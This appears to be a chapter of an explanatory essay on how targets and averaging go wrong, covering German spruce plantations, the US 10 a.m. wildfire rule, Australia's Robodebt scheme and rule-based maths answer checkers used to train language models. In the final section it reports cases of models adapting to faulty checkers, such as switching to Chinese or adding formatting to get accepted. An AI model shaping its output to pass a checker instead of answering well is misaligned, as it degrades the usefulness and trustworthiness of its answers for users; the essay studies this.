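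Poor growth in later rotations had other causes too. For generations, villagers had raked up leaf litter as bedding for their animals, which stripped nutrients from the soil regardless of what grew there. Eilhard Wiedemann reported in 1923 that spruce was failing in parts of Saxony, including second- and third-generation stands. The British forester Julian Evans reviewed the evidence on plantations in 1999 and concluded that the main problem had been planting spruce on unsuitable ground. Scott uses the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", for the decline of the planted forests, but Germans adopted the term around 1980 for damage they blamed on air pollution.

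The growth records are hard to reconcile with a general decline. Forestry research stations across Europe set up long-term plots from the 1870s onwards. The first evaluations found that pure Norway spruce or Douglas fir produced far more wood than any mixture on many sites, which disappointed those who hoped that mixing species would raise yields. Pretzsch and colleagues (2014), in *Forest Stand Growth Dynamics in Central Europe Have Accelerated Since 1870*, used the oldest surviving plots and found that stands of spruce and beech were adding volume 10 to 30 per cent faster than in 1960. They attributed this mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons. A better climate could hide a loss of fertility, so the finding doesn't refute Plochmann's account of the soil, but it does mean that the loss of 20 to 30 per cent can't be assumed to apply to planted forests in general.

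German foresters continued to rely on conifers. Plochmann put softwoods at 70 per cent of the forest in 1969, and figures for the mid-1980s in Bergen, Behrndt and Pfister's *Germany* add up to 69 per cent, although most of the country's natural forest would be beech. Some regions did change course. Between 1975 and 1995, foresters in Lower Saxony planned to fell 1,400 hectares of oak and plant 10,450, much of it where other species had stood.

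### Out by ten in the morning

German forestry methods spread abroad. Gifford Pinchot, the first chief of the United States Forest Service, had studied at the French forestry school in Nancy, where the teaching was based on German forestry. The agency was five years old in 1910, when fires burned about three million acres in Idaho and Montana. The fires lasted about 36 hours, destroyed five towns and killed at least 85 people, according to CalMatters' *What is the 10 am rule?* (2026).

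Ferdinand Silcox had been a quartermaster in the region during that fire. Afterwards he argued, as the University of Idaho Library recounts, that enough science, technology and manpower could eliminate fire from the landscape. As chief of the Forest Service, he set out the policy in a memo on 25 May 1935, *Fire Suppression Policy*. He called for "fast, energetic, and thorough suppression of all fires in all locations" whenever the weather might be dangerous. A crew that failed to control a fire on the first day was to aim for control by ten o'clock the next morning, or failing that, by ten the morning after. The memo's wording does not limit the rule to fires that people had started, although Montana Free Press describes it that way in *The Forest Service and fire*.

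Until then, the Forest Service had tried to match its spending on fire protection to the value of what might burn. Much of the land was abandoned farms or logged-over forest with little market value, so by that standard many fires did not justify a large crew. The agency set the standard aside after the Civilian Conservation Corps, a Depression works programme, supplied a large workforce. In 1940 it added smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in to remote fires.

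The rule treated a low fire in a remote pine forest the same way as a blaze heading for a town. In the dry ponderosa pine forests of the West, many low fires had been useful. Before suppression, a fire passed through such a forest roughly every five to twenty-five years. It burned fallen needles, dead branches and most of the seedlings, while thick bark protected the mature pines. This left little fuel on the ground, so the next fire stayed low too.

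When crews put these fires out, the needles and dead wood stayed on the ground and the seedlings grew up. Young firs, which tolerate shade better than pines, filled the gaps. Their lower branches can now carry a ground fire into the crowns, where it can kill even the big pines. In the earlier calculation of wasted effort, a large enough budget made the surplus target harmless, but in these forests a larger budget did more damage, because each small fire the crews put out left fuel for a later one.

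That history does not hold for every forest. Much of Yellowstone is lodgepole pine, which naturally burns intensely at intervals of a century or more, so a few decades of firefighting had not interrupted a cycle of frequent, low-intensity fires there. Most ecologists attribute the Yellowstone fires of 1988 mainly to drought and wind, although the journalist Timothy Egan, whom CalMatters quotes, blames suppression.

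Federal agencies gave up the rule in stages. The National Park Service began letting some natural fires burn in 1968, and the Forest Service modified its policy in 1971. In 1972 it adopted its first wilderness fire plan, for the Selway-Bitterroot area of Idaho and Montana, and in 1978 it abandoned the 10 a.m. rule. The National Interagency Fire Center, in *The History of Wildland Firefighting*, says further changes in 1995 and 2014 strengthened the acceptance of fire as part of the landscape.

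### Which fires get through

Suppression stops 95 to 98 per cent of wildfires, according to the Forest Service scientist David Calkin. That is an excellent result by the measure in the 10 a.m. rule, but crews easily put out low fires in mild weather and cannot stop intense fires in high wind, so the fires that escape are mostly the intense ones. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the *suppression bias* in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. They distinguish it from the *suppression paradox*, in which putting out a fire today leaves more fuel for a later one. The bias takes effect immediately, even if no extra fuel builds up.

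Either effect is difficult to measure in the field, because there are almost no landscapes where people leave every fire alone. Kreider and colleagues therefore simulated thousands of fires, running each under five policies with the same weather, fuel and starting point. One policy was no suppression. Three, of increasing strength, were "regressive", meaning they removed low-intensity fire more than high-intensity fire, as real firefighting does. The last was "progressive" and concentrated on the more intense fires, up to the point where nobody can stop them. The model scored severity from 0 (unburned) to 3 (most severe), and they ran it 40 times across a range of dryness and fuel loads.

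| Measure | No suppression | Maximum suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of burned area from the largest 1% of fires | 4% | 91% |
| Yearly growth in burned area as the climate dries | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years |
| Time for burned area to double as fuel accumulates | 94 years | 19 years |

Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression. Average severity rose by about 0.21 points, as much as 102 years of a drying climate raised it in the model. Progressive suppression lowered the high-severity share by about 15 to 17 per cent compared with no suppression.

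These results concern proportions and rates of growth, so they are easy to misread. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area that burns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsuppressed fires would burn 1,000 hectares, 200 of them severely. If suppression cuts the total to 300 hectares and doubles the severe share to 40 per cent, only 120 hectares burn severely. The average fire is more severe, but less land burns severely overall unless the burned area grows fast enough, for long enough, to cancel the reduction.

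*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, another simulation, found that strong active suppression in Mediterranean landscapes reduced the burned area by up to about 89 per cent, with little difference between climate scenarios. An opportunistic strategy, which takes advantage of recently burned ground, reduced it by only 9 to 11 per cent. Large fires also made up a smaller share of the burned area under strong suppression, the reverse of what Kreider and colleagues found. Much therefore depends on how well a model assumes crews can fight large fires, and neither simulation can show how well they actually can.

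Breakthrough Journal's *Trump's Reorganization Adds to Perfect Storm of Wildfire Risk* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of western US forests in which treating forests to remove fuel reduced wildfire severity by roughly 62 to 72 per cent compared with untreated areas. Thinning followed by deliberate burning worked best. A 2025 study of California's 2020 fire season found that deliberate burning lowered severity by 16 per cent on average and net smoke by 14 per cent. About 117 million acres are at high or very high risk, and federal agencies treat five to seven million acres a year. At that pace, treating them all once would take 17 to 23 years, by which time the first acres would have grown new fuel.

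### Fires near homes

The case for putting fires out quickly is strongest where people live. The 2018 Camp Fire killed more than 80 people in and around Paradise, California. In August 2026 a fire jumped the Spokane River in Washington State, destroyed more than 600 structures and forced 60,000 people to leave (The Daily World, *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk*, 2026). Near a town, a small fire is a deviation that matters, because nobody can be sure the wind will not rise. The proponents' case also includes smoke, and the floods and landslides that can follow when a large fire strips a slope of vegetation (Colorado Politics, *Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy*, 2026).

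None of this requires the same response in a remote wilderness, but federal policy has moved back towards a uniform response. In April 2026 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, told agency leaders to use "a full suppression strategy" across all land jurisdictions. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, asked for prompt and decisive suppression, balanced against firefighters' safety and the chance of success. AP's *Full suppression* (2026) called the policy a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend. Tom Schultz, the chief of the Forest Service, defended it before Congress in July, saying that keeping fires small protects crews and communities and saves money.

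That summer four firefighters died after a helicopter had taken their crew to a remote part of Colorado to attack what were then small fires. High wind drove the fire over them, and heavy smoke prevented a rescue helicopter from landing. One accident can't show what a different policy would have done, but it does show that attacking a distant fire endangers firefighters even before suppression lets any fuel build up. Suppression also can't always protect a town. Spokane's assistant fire chief said no fire department in the country could handle a wind-driven fire of that size.

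Officials also face lopsided incentives. Bobbie Scopa, who fought fires for 45 years, told CalMatters that anyone who lights a fire, or chooses not to put one out, is responsible for everything bad that follows. But when officials do put a fire out, nobody has to answer for the fuel that builds up afterward.

### Does less variation mean less resilience?

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, the ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996) proposed a general explanation for histories like these. They argue that reducing the natural variation in a system makes it less resilient, so a smaller shock can push it into a different and often worse state. Because control succeeds at first, agencies grow rigid and industries come to depend on the steady supply. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should retain "critical types and ranges of natural variation".

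Dry pine forests fit this claim well. Frequent small fires kept large ones rare, and when crews put out the small fires, the forests became easier to destroy. The institutional half of the claim fits too. Kreider and colleagues point out that if only extreme fires escape, people experience fire only at its worst and become less willing to let any fire burn, which strengthens the demand for suppression. Their simulation supports the ecological half less than it may seem to, because they set fuel as an input. The model could show the bias towards severe fires, but not a forest gradually losing its ability to recover.

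The German evidence is harder to interpret, because Plochmann's figure measures how much wood a stand produces, and a productive stand can still be fragile. How a stand fares in a bad year is a better test, since trees of one age and species are vulnerable to the same storms and insects. Between 2018 and early 2021, Germany lost about 500,000 hectares of trees, nearly 5 per cent of its forest, to drought, storms and bark beetles, according to the German Aerospace Center's estimate from satellite images. Spruce suffered most, particularly on low ground where it would not naturally grow. But the drought was exceptional and beech suffered too, so uniform planting explains only part of the loss.

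Plochmann's experience with Douglas fir is evidence against any simple rule in favour of variety. German foresters distrusted this American species and, to spread the risk, planted it in small groups among beech, spruce and pine. The firs outgrew their neighbours, stood above them "like little towers or chimneys", and blew down in the first strong storm. In its native range the coastal variety grows in large pure stands after a fire, and Plochmann concluded that Germans should plant it that way too. For Japanese larch he recommended the opposite, a mixture with beech to protect the soil.

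This is consistent with Holling and Meffe's rule, which protects only "critical" variation of a "natural" kind, because small clumps of Douglas fir were neither. But to apply the rule, a manager has to know which variation is critical before removing any, and the results come too slowly for him to learn this from experience. Deming's funnel gives worse results within a few drops, whereas suppression can reduce fires for decades before enough fuel builds up to reverse the gain, and Plochmann thought the harm from pure spruce took about a century to show clearly. He told Maunder and Mason that foresters should be conservative because one mistake in a hundred years could ruin the result.

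## Robodebt: uneven incomes read as overpayments

Foresters who planted to a yield table waited decades to find out whether its projections were right. When the Australian government began checking welfare payments against projections of people's incomes, news outlets were widely reporting mistakes within about four months of the full launch, but the government continued the checks for almost three more years.

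The scheme Australians call Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 under the Department of Human Services, which pays benefits through a programme called Centrelink. It had the reasonable aim of finding people who had earned more than they declared while on a benefit and recovering the overpayments. Under the Social Security Act, a person's payment depends on what they earn in each fortnight, so that help arrives when they have little coming in. But the tax office held employers' figures for a whole financial year, or for whatever part of it the employer had entered. Officials estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the total evenly among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*.

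Averaging made an even income the standard, though nobody needed benefit recipients to earn the same amount every fortnight. An honest declaration below the average therefore looked like an understatement.

### From tax record to debt

The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which the government agreed with a former student, Deanna Amato, for a test case, describes the procedure as it stood in 2017 and early 2018:

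1. The department obtained from the tax office the amounts that employers had reported paying a person in a past financial year.
2. It multiplied the total by the share of the year that the person had spent on a benefit, and compared the result with the income they had declared. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking for an explanation.
3. If 28 days passed without a reply, a compliance officer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment and worked out what benefit that income would have allowed in each fortnight.
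4. If this produced a debt of more than $50, the officer searched the person's file for an explanation and tried twice to telephone.
5. If the difference remained unexplained, the officer treated the averaged income as the actual income and raised the debt. People who had not supplied information also paid a penalty of 10 per cent.

The file already held evidence about individual fortnights in the person's own declarations. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed on Amato's behalf, officers had instructions not to treat those declarations as "suitable information" unless the department had previously verified them, although averaged tax data could count as suitable.

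In the earlier online version, people could incur a false debt by answering truthfully. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. The overview describes recipients who logged on and confirmed their employer's name and their earnings for the year, both of which were correct. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average those earnings, often over the whole year, even if they had worked for only part of it.

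### An invented example

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, $26,000 in total. She then leaves her job to study. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, correctly declares no income, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She can earn $400 a fortnight before her benefit falls (the *free area*), and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents (the *taper*).

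Averaging assigns her $26,000 ÷ 26, or $1,000, in every fortnight. On that income her payment should have been lower by

(1,000 − 400) × 0.5 = $300

Over 13 fortnights on the benefit, the false debt comes to $3,900, and the penalty adds another $390. All 13 of her declarations were correct, so each supposed overpayment is a false rejection.

The whole debt comes from averaging over the wrong period. If her employer had told the tax office the dates she worked, officials would have spread the $26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights, and none of it would have fallen in the months when she was on the benefit. But employers only had to state the financial year.

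### Why the payment at average income is not the average payment

Averaging can give the wrong answer even when the period is right, because the payment rule has bends in it. With the same invented figures, someone who earns y dollars in a fortnight receives

max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, y − 400))

The payment stays at $500 until earnings reach $400, falls in a straight line, and reaches zero at $1,400, where it stays. Along the straight part, the payment at average income equals the average of the payments. Across a bend it does not. Here are three people who are entitled to claim in both of two fortnights:

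| Earnings | Correct payments | Payments at average income | Total according to averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600, then $1,000 | $400 + $200 = $600 | $300 + $300 = $600 | Correct |
| $0, then $800 | $500 + $300 = $800 | $500 + $500 = $1,000 | $200 underpaid |
| $0, then $2,000 | $500 + $0 = $500 | $200 + $200 = $400 | $100 overpaid |

Averaging can make the government appear to have paid too little when a person's earnings are within the free area in some fortnights and above it in others, or too much when their earnings cross the point where the payment runs out. For the person who earned $600 and $1,000, averaging gives the correct total, but they still appear to have received $100 too much in one fortnight and $100 too little in the next. They owe nothing only if officials offset the two amounts.

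The published descriptions of the scheme mention no remedy for apparent underpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) says that the department calculated how much averaged income exceeded declared income. Under the agreed procedure, officers added up the fortnightly differences and continued only if the total was a debt of more than $50, so a person whose total was an underpayment received no payment. It is not clear from this whether an apparent underpayment in one fortnight reduced the debt from another.

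This turns random error into debt. If averaging overstated some people's debts and understated others' by the same amount, the errors would cancel across the population, but only the people whose debts were overstated would receive letters. In Deming's funnel experiment, by contrast, the operator corrects for misses in both directions.

### How uneven the incomes were

Averaging would have done little harm if most recipients had had steady wages. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, analysed government data on how steady their wages were for the Royal Commission and summarised his findings on Austaxpolicy. The data covered 2010–11 to 2018–19 and included payment types that accounted for about 91 per cent of the people whose records the department reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

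Among people on youth payments who had any income, fewer than 3 per cent had a stable income over the financial year. The share was about 5 per cent for Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, and for Austudy, which supports students aged 25 or older, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Of the people whose incomes varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when their earnings differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when they differed by over $200. With a 50-cent taper, a $200 difference can change one fortnight's payment by $100, twice the amount that moved a review to the next step.

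Many people also moved on or off benefits partway through a year, as in the invented example. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and about 500,000 more joined during the year.

These figures show that averaging nearly always gave the wrong income for a particular fortnight. They do not show how many people issued with debts owed nothing, since a casual worker's earnings can be both uneven and under-declared. The Royal Commission accepted that honest mistakes were hard to avoid, because employers' pay periods often did not match Centrelink's fortnights.

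Government policy was partly responsible for the uneven incomes. Whiteford counts more than 20 amendments to social security law since 1980 that encouraged recipients to take part-time and casual work. One measure, the Working Credit, was designed to let people keep more of their benefit when they took irregular shifts. Robodebt's income averaging then treated the resulting variation in their earnings as a sign of overpayment.

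### Deanna Amato's $1.48

Amato worked for a café in Melbourne and began full-time study in February 2012. She received Austudy from 4 April and reported her earnings each fortnight. Her employer put her earnings for the financial year at $24,811. More than five years later, the department divided this total by the year's 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 a fortnight. From this average it calculated that she had received $2,924.28 too much between 21 March and 26 June 2012, or about $418 a fortnight.

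The department sent its letters to an address she had left in 2014, and kept using it after one letter came back marked "return to sender". An officer rang her on 27 and 28 February 2018 and left messages. Less than an hour after the second call, the officer decided to apply the averaged data. The department demanded $3,215.38, including the penalty. In September the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She learned of the debt only the following January, from her accountant.

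She asked for an explanation, and an officer checked the debt and found that it included a fortnight for which the department had paid her nothing. The officer removed that fortnight but left the rest, so she still allegedly owed $2,504.42 plus a penalty.

Amato sued in June 2019. In July the department used its legal powers to ask her employer and her bank for records, which it could have done before raising the debt. Her employer replied within a week. According to the facts she and the Commonwealth of Australia agreed on, the new result was that the department had paid her $1.48 too much in one fortnight and $3.81 too little in another. It had also failed to pay her $482.83 for the fortnight it had earlier counted as an overpayment. The department told her about the $1.48 and waived it. Victoria Legal Aid noted that, on balance, the department had underpaid her by $485.16.

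In November 2019 the government conceded the case. In its orders, quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the court called the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

### Twenty thousand reviews a year, then 866,857

The department had compared tax data with benefit records for years before Robodebt, and had sometimes averaged incomes. What changed was the use it made of the results. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* lists the differences:

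| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Files | About 20,000 a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies and likeliest overpayments | 866,857 planned for the first three financial years covered |
| Use of tax data | A reason to open a review | Enough to raise a debt |
| Who looked for evidence | A compliance officer, who checked the file, asked the person and, if necessary, required details from the employer | The person |
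| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement that it matched their real income | Automatic if the person did not supply information that the department accepted |
| Staff | An officer on each file | Mostly none, as planned |
| Years covered | One at a time | Back to 2010–11 |

The plan came to about 289,000 reviews for each financial year, more than 14 times as many as before. Staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files for those years, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. Officials nevertheless seem to have assumed that the unexamined discrepancies would contain proportionally as many debts. Extending the search to weaker cases was bound to lower the proportion of real overpayments, and the department was at the same time removing the staff who could have distinguished these from false ones.

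The government expected the package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the letters omitted the compliance division's telephone number to make people respond online. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to show that they had not been overpaid, instead of the department having to show that they had. Some had to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

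The best argument for averaging by default was that people who owed money could otherwise avoid repaying it by ignoring their letters. In 2017 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that the government could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if someone failed to respond. The concern is fair, but the department running the scheme could have got the evidence from employers, as it eventually did for Amato. It also used averaging routinely, not as a last resort. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and by 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 76 per cent of the people in the online scheme, 99,404 in all.

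According to the class action judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The asserted debts averaged about $4,070 per person.

The government had no legal basis to demand the $1.763 billion, but some of the people must really have received too much. Nobody knows how many, because averaging could not show who had been overpaid. Comparing tax and benefit records did uncover genuine debts when someone then checked the evidence. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the 2021 judgment, officials had worked out the debts of about 202,000 class action members from payslips, bank statements and similar records instead of averages. Murphy thought these members' claims were weak.

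He also declared that an averaged debt was invalid if the government relied solely on tax data and had no other evidence to support its assumption about the person's income, such as evidence that they probably earned a constant amount each fortnight. The legal fault was therefore narrow, because averaging was acceptable for someone with a steady wage if officials checked that it was steady.

### The advice that officials set aside

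The department had heard about the problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law, and policy staff there added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the scheme together with the necessary legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it three weeks later.

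Several later warnings did not stop the averaging either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, overturned individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department recalculated those debts but kept averaging everyone else's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the department could do this quietly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. In August 2018 a private law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, and nobody asked for a final version. The government stopped only after its Solicitor-General gave similar advice in September 2019, announcing on 19 November that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged tax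 data.

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think it was "a stuff-up". The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 was much harsher, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and describing a cover-up. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. In 2026 it found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the other department while preparing the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both serious corrupt conduct. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

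The dishonesty explains why the scheme lasted so long, but the false debts came from the arithmetic. If Parliament had passed a law that allowed averaging, the woman in the invented example would have lawfully owed $3,900, even though she still would not have earned $1,000 a fortnight while studying. But if officials had taken the legal advice seriously, they would have had to drop averaging or change the law in public, and they might well have noticed the flaw while doing so.

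The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) mostly proposed changes to institutions. Its 57 recommendations include attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals and setting up a body to audit automated decisions. One recommendation bears directly on the measure. Under it, departments that automate decisions should publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. That could have helped here, because the flaw was easy to see once someone knew the method. Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017 but thought at the time that Centrelink couldn't possibly have done it.

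### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government promised to refund every averaged debt that people had paid and to cancel the rest. The class action settled for a further $112 million, which Murphy approved in 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the lawyers went back to court and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which concerns officials who knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. Beach (2026) approved another $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone in the class action died. Beach wrote that many deaths connected to the assertion of a Robodebt had been documented.

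SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, against the $1.7 billion it had hoped to save. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The $2.4 billion is close to the sum of the cancelled debts, the two settlements and the latest legal and administrative costs, so most of it appears to be money the government never had a right to collect. About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running it expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. For people who chose an individual assessment, it expects to start payments in mid-2028.

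## Maths answer checkers that reject correct answers

A program that marks maths answers may reject a language model's correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer, such as "45°" instead of π/4. Robodebt made a similar mistake when it counted honest income declarations as understatements because they fell below an average. Developers use answer checkers to train models as well as to test them, so a wrong mark changes what a model learns.

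Developers call this kind of training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a question several times. A program called a checker or verifier extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with a reference answer. The attempt earns 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and training then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For programming questions, the checker runs tests instead. The method is cheap because nobody has to read the answers. Most open reasoning models rely on it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a preprint by two independent researchers that surveys 58 studies.

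The intended goal is a model that gets the maths right, but the specified objective is a final answer that one particular program can match to one particular piece of text. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was asked for the number of points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same number, and the checker rejected it.

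### Scoring an attempt against its group

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts at the same question:

score = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and four are correct, but the checker rejects two of the correct ones because of how they are written. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each accepted attempt a score of about 1.73 and every other attempt, including the two rejected correct ones, about −0.58.

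| Attempts | Score with this checker | Score with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, accepted | +1.73 | +1 |
| 2 correct, rejected | −0.58 | +1 |
| 4 wrong | −0.58 | −1 |

Training therefore discourages the two rejected correct attempts as much as the wrong ones, and discourages the wrong ones less than it should.

The damage depends on how often the model already answers the question correctly. If only one attempt in eight is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If all eight attempts are correct, a perfect checker would also give each a score of 0, since there is nothing to correct. But if the checker rejects one of them, that attempt scores −2.65 and the others +0.38, and the model can learn only how to write the answer from this group.

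### How much of the signal is left

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two error rates. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 minus the false-rejection rate on average, while a wrong answer earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference between them is what the model can learn from:

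J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

In the group of eight, the checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected half the correct ones, so J is 0.5. The four correct attempts average +0.25 and the wrong ones −0.25 before division by the standard deviation. That gap of 0.5 is half of what a perfect checker would give. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap to 1.15, compared with 2 for a perfect checker, so J measures the lost signal exactly only if the scoring omits this division.

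When J is positive, correct answers receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average, so the checker's errors slow learning but don't reverse it. When J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and when it is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average.

All of this assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Under that assumption, a correct answer in degrees is as likely to be rejected as one in radians. But a checker that can't convert degrees to radians will reject "45°" every time the reference answer is π/4.

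Suppose that in the group of eight, the two accepted attempts gave π/4 and the two rejected ones gave 45°. J is still 0.5. If the rejections were random, correct answers in either form would average +0.25 over many such groups, before the division. If the checker follows a fixed rule that accepts π/4 and rejects 45°, π/4 always gets +0.75 and 45° always gets −0.25, the same as a wrong answer. The model then learns both to solve the problem and to write the result in radians. Cai and colleagues represent the second effect with an extra covariance term, not included in J, which measures how far the checker's verdicts vary with features of the answer, other than correctness, that training can change.

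How much harm a checker does by rejecting correct answers depends on whether the model can write them another way. A model can usually pick up a new notation, and most of the rejections can then stop because it uses the rejected form less as training goes on. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model began answering in Chinese, and another in which a model got past the checker by adding the typesetting command that draws a box round an answer. The box is harmless, but a switch to Chinese is a nuisance for anyone who asked in English.

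For some questions, the checker rejects the correct answer however it is written, for example when the answer is a phrase and the checker can only compare numbers. Every attempt scores 0, so the model learns nothing from those questions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *TinyV* that developers often leave hard-to-check questions out of training.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model attempt more than 250,000 maths problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 attempts that had a properly marked final answer. Two larger language models reviewed these rejections, and the researchers counted an attempt as correct only if both models judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected attempts, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these 87,000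 by hand and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences of notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5 per cent is the share of the checker's rejections that were mistaken. The false-rejection rate, which is needed to calculate J, is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and it can be much lower. Suppose a model gets 900 questions right and 100 wrong, and the checker rejects all the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. Then 37.5 per cent of its rejections are mistakes, but its false-rejection rate is 60/900, or 6.7 per cent. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) calls the 38.5 per cent a false-negative rate, which makes the checker sound much worse than it may be.

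Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four maths collections. They compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, after confirming that GPT-4o's closely matched human judgments. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, about 99 per cent or more of those the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected between 5 and 22 per cent of correct answers, depending on the checker and the collection. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the checkers rejected between 42 and 65 per cent of correct answers.

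Huang and colleagues also found that false rejections became more common as the models they tested got stronger. They attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers are more complicated to write and so harder for rules to match. A checker that seems adequate at the start of a project may therefore reject correct answers more often as the model improves.

Xin, an independent researcher, generated test cases that needed no judge. A program rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or replacing a fraction with an equivalent one, so a checker that rejects a rewrite is certainly wrong. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them.

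Most of these failures had little to do with mathematics. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of them. The library could accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Xin points out that these formatting problems are mostly trivial to fix. Earlier reports had blamed the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation.

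The figures range from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent depending on the configuration, but they are not estimates of what happens in training, because models don't produce these rewrites in the proportions tested. The four figures also cover slightly different rewrites, because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds it is supposed to handle.

One of the four checkers accepts some wrong answers because it allows any number within 0.01 per cent of the reference, presumably to allow for rounding. It therefore accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, but rejects 9,999 when the reference is 9,998. It accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was lower.

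### What the rejections cost in training

Xu and colleagues used Prime Verifier to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on 5,000 difficult questions. Early in training, the checker marked every attempt wrong on about half the questions, while the reviewing models did so on only 35 per cent. On roughly 15 per cent of the questions, then, the model had answered correctly at least once but learned nothing from it.

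TinyV is a small model trained to recheck answers that the checker rejects. A model trained with the checker alone averaged 51.82 per cent on four sets of test questions, while one trained with TinyV's second check averaged 54.46 per cent.

| Test set | Checker alone | With second check |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
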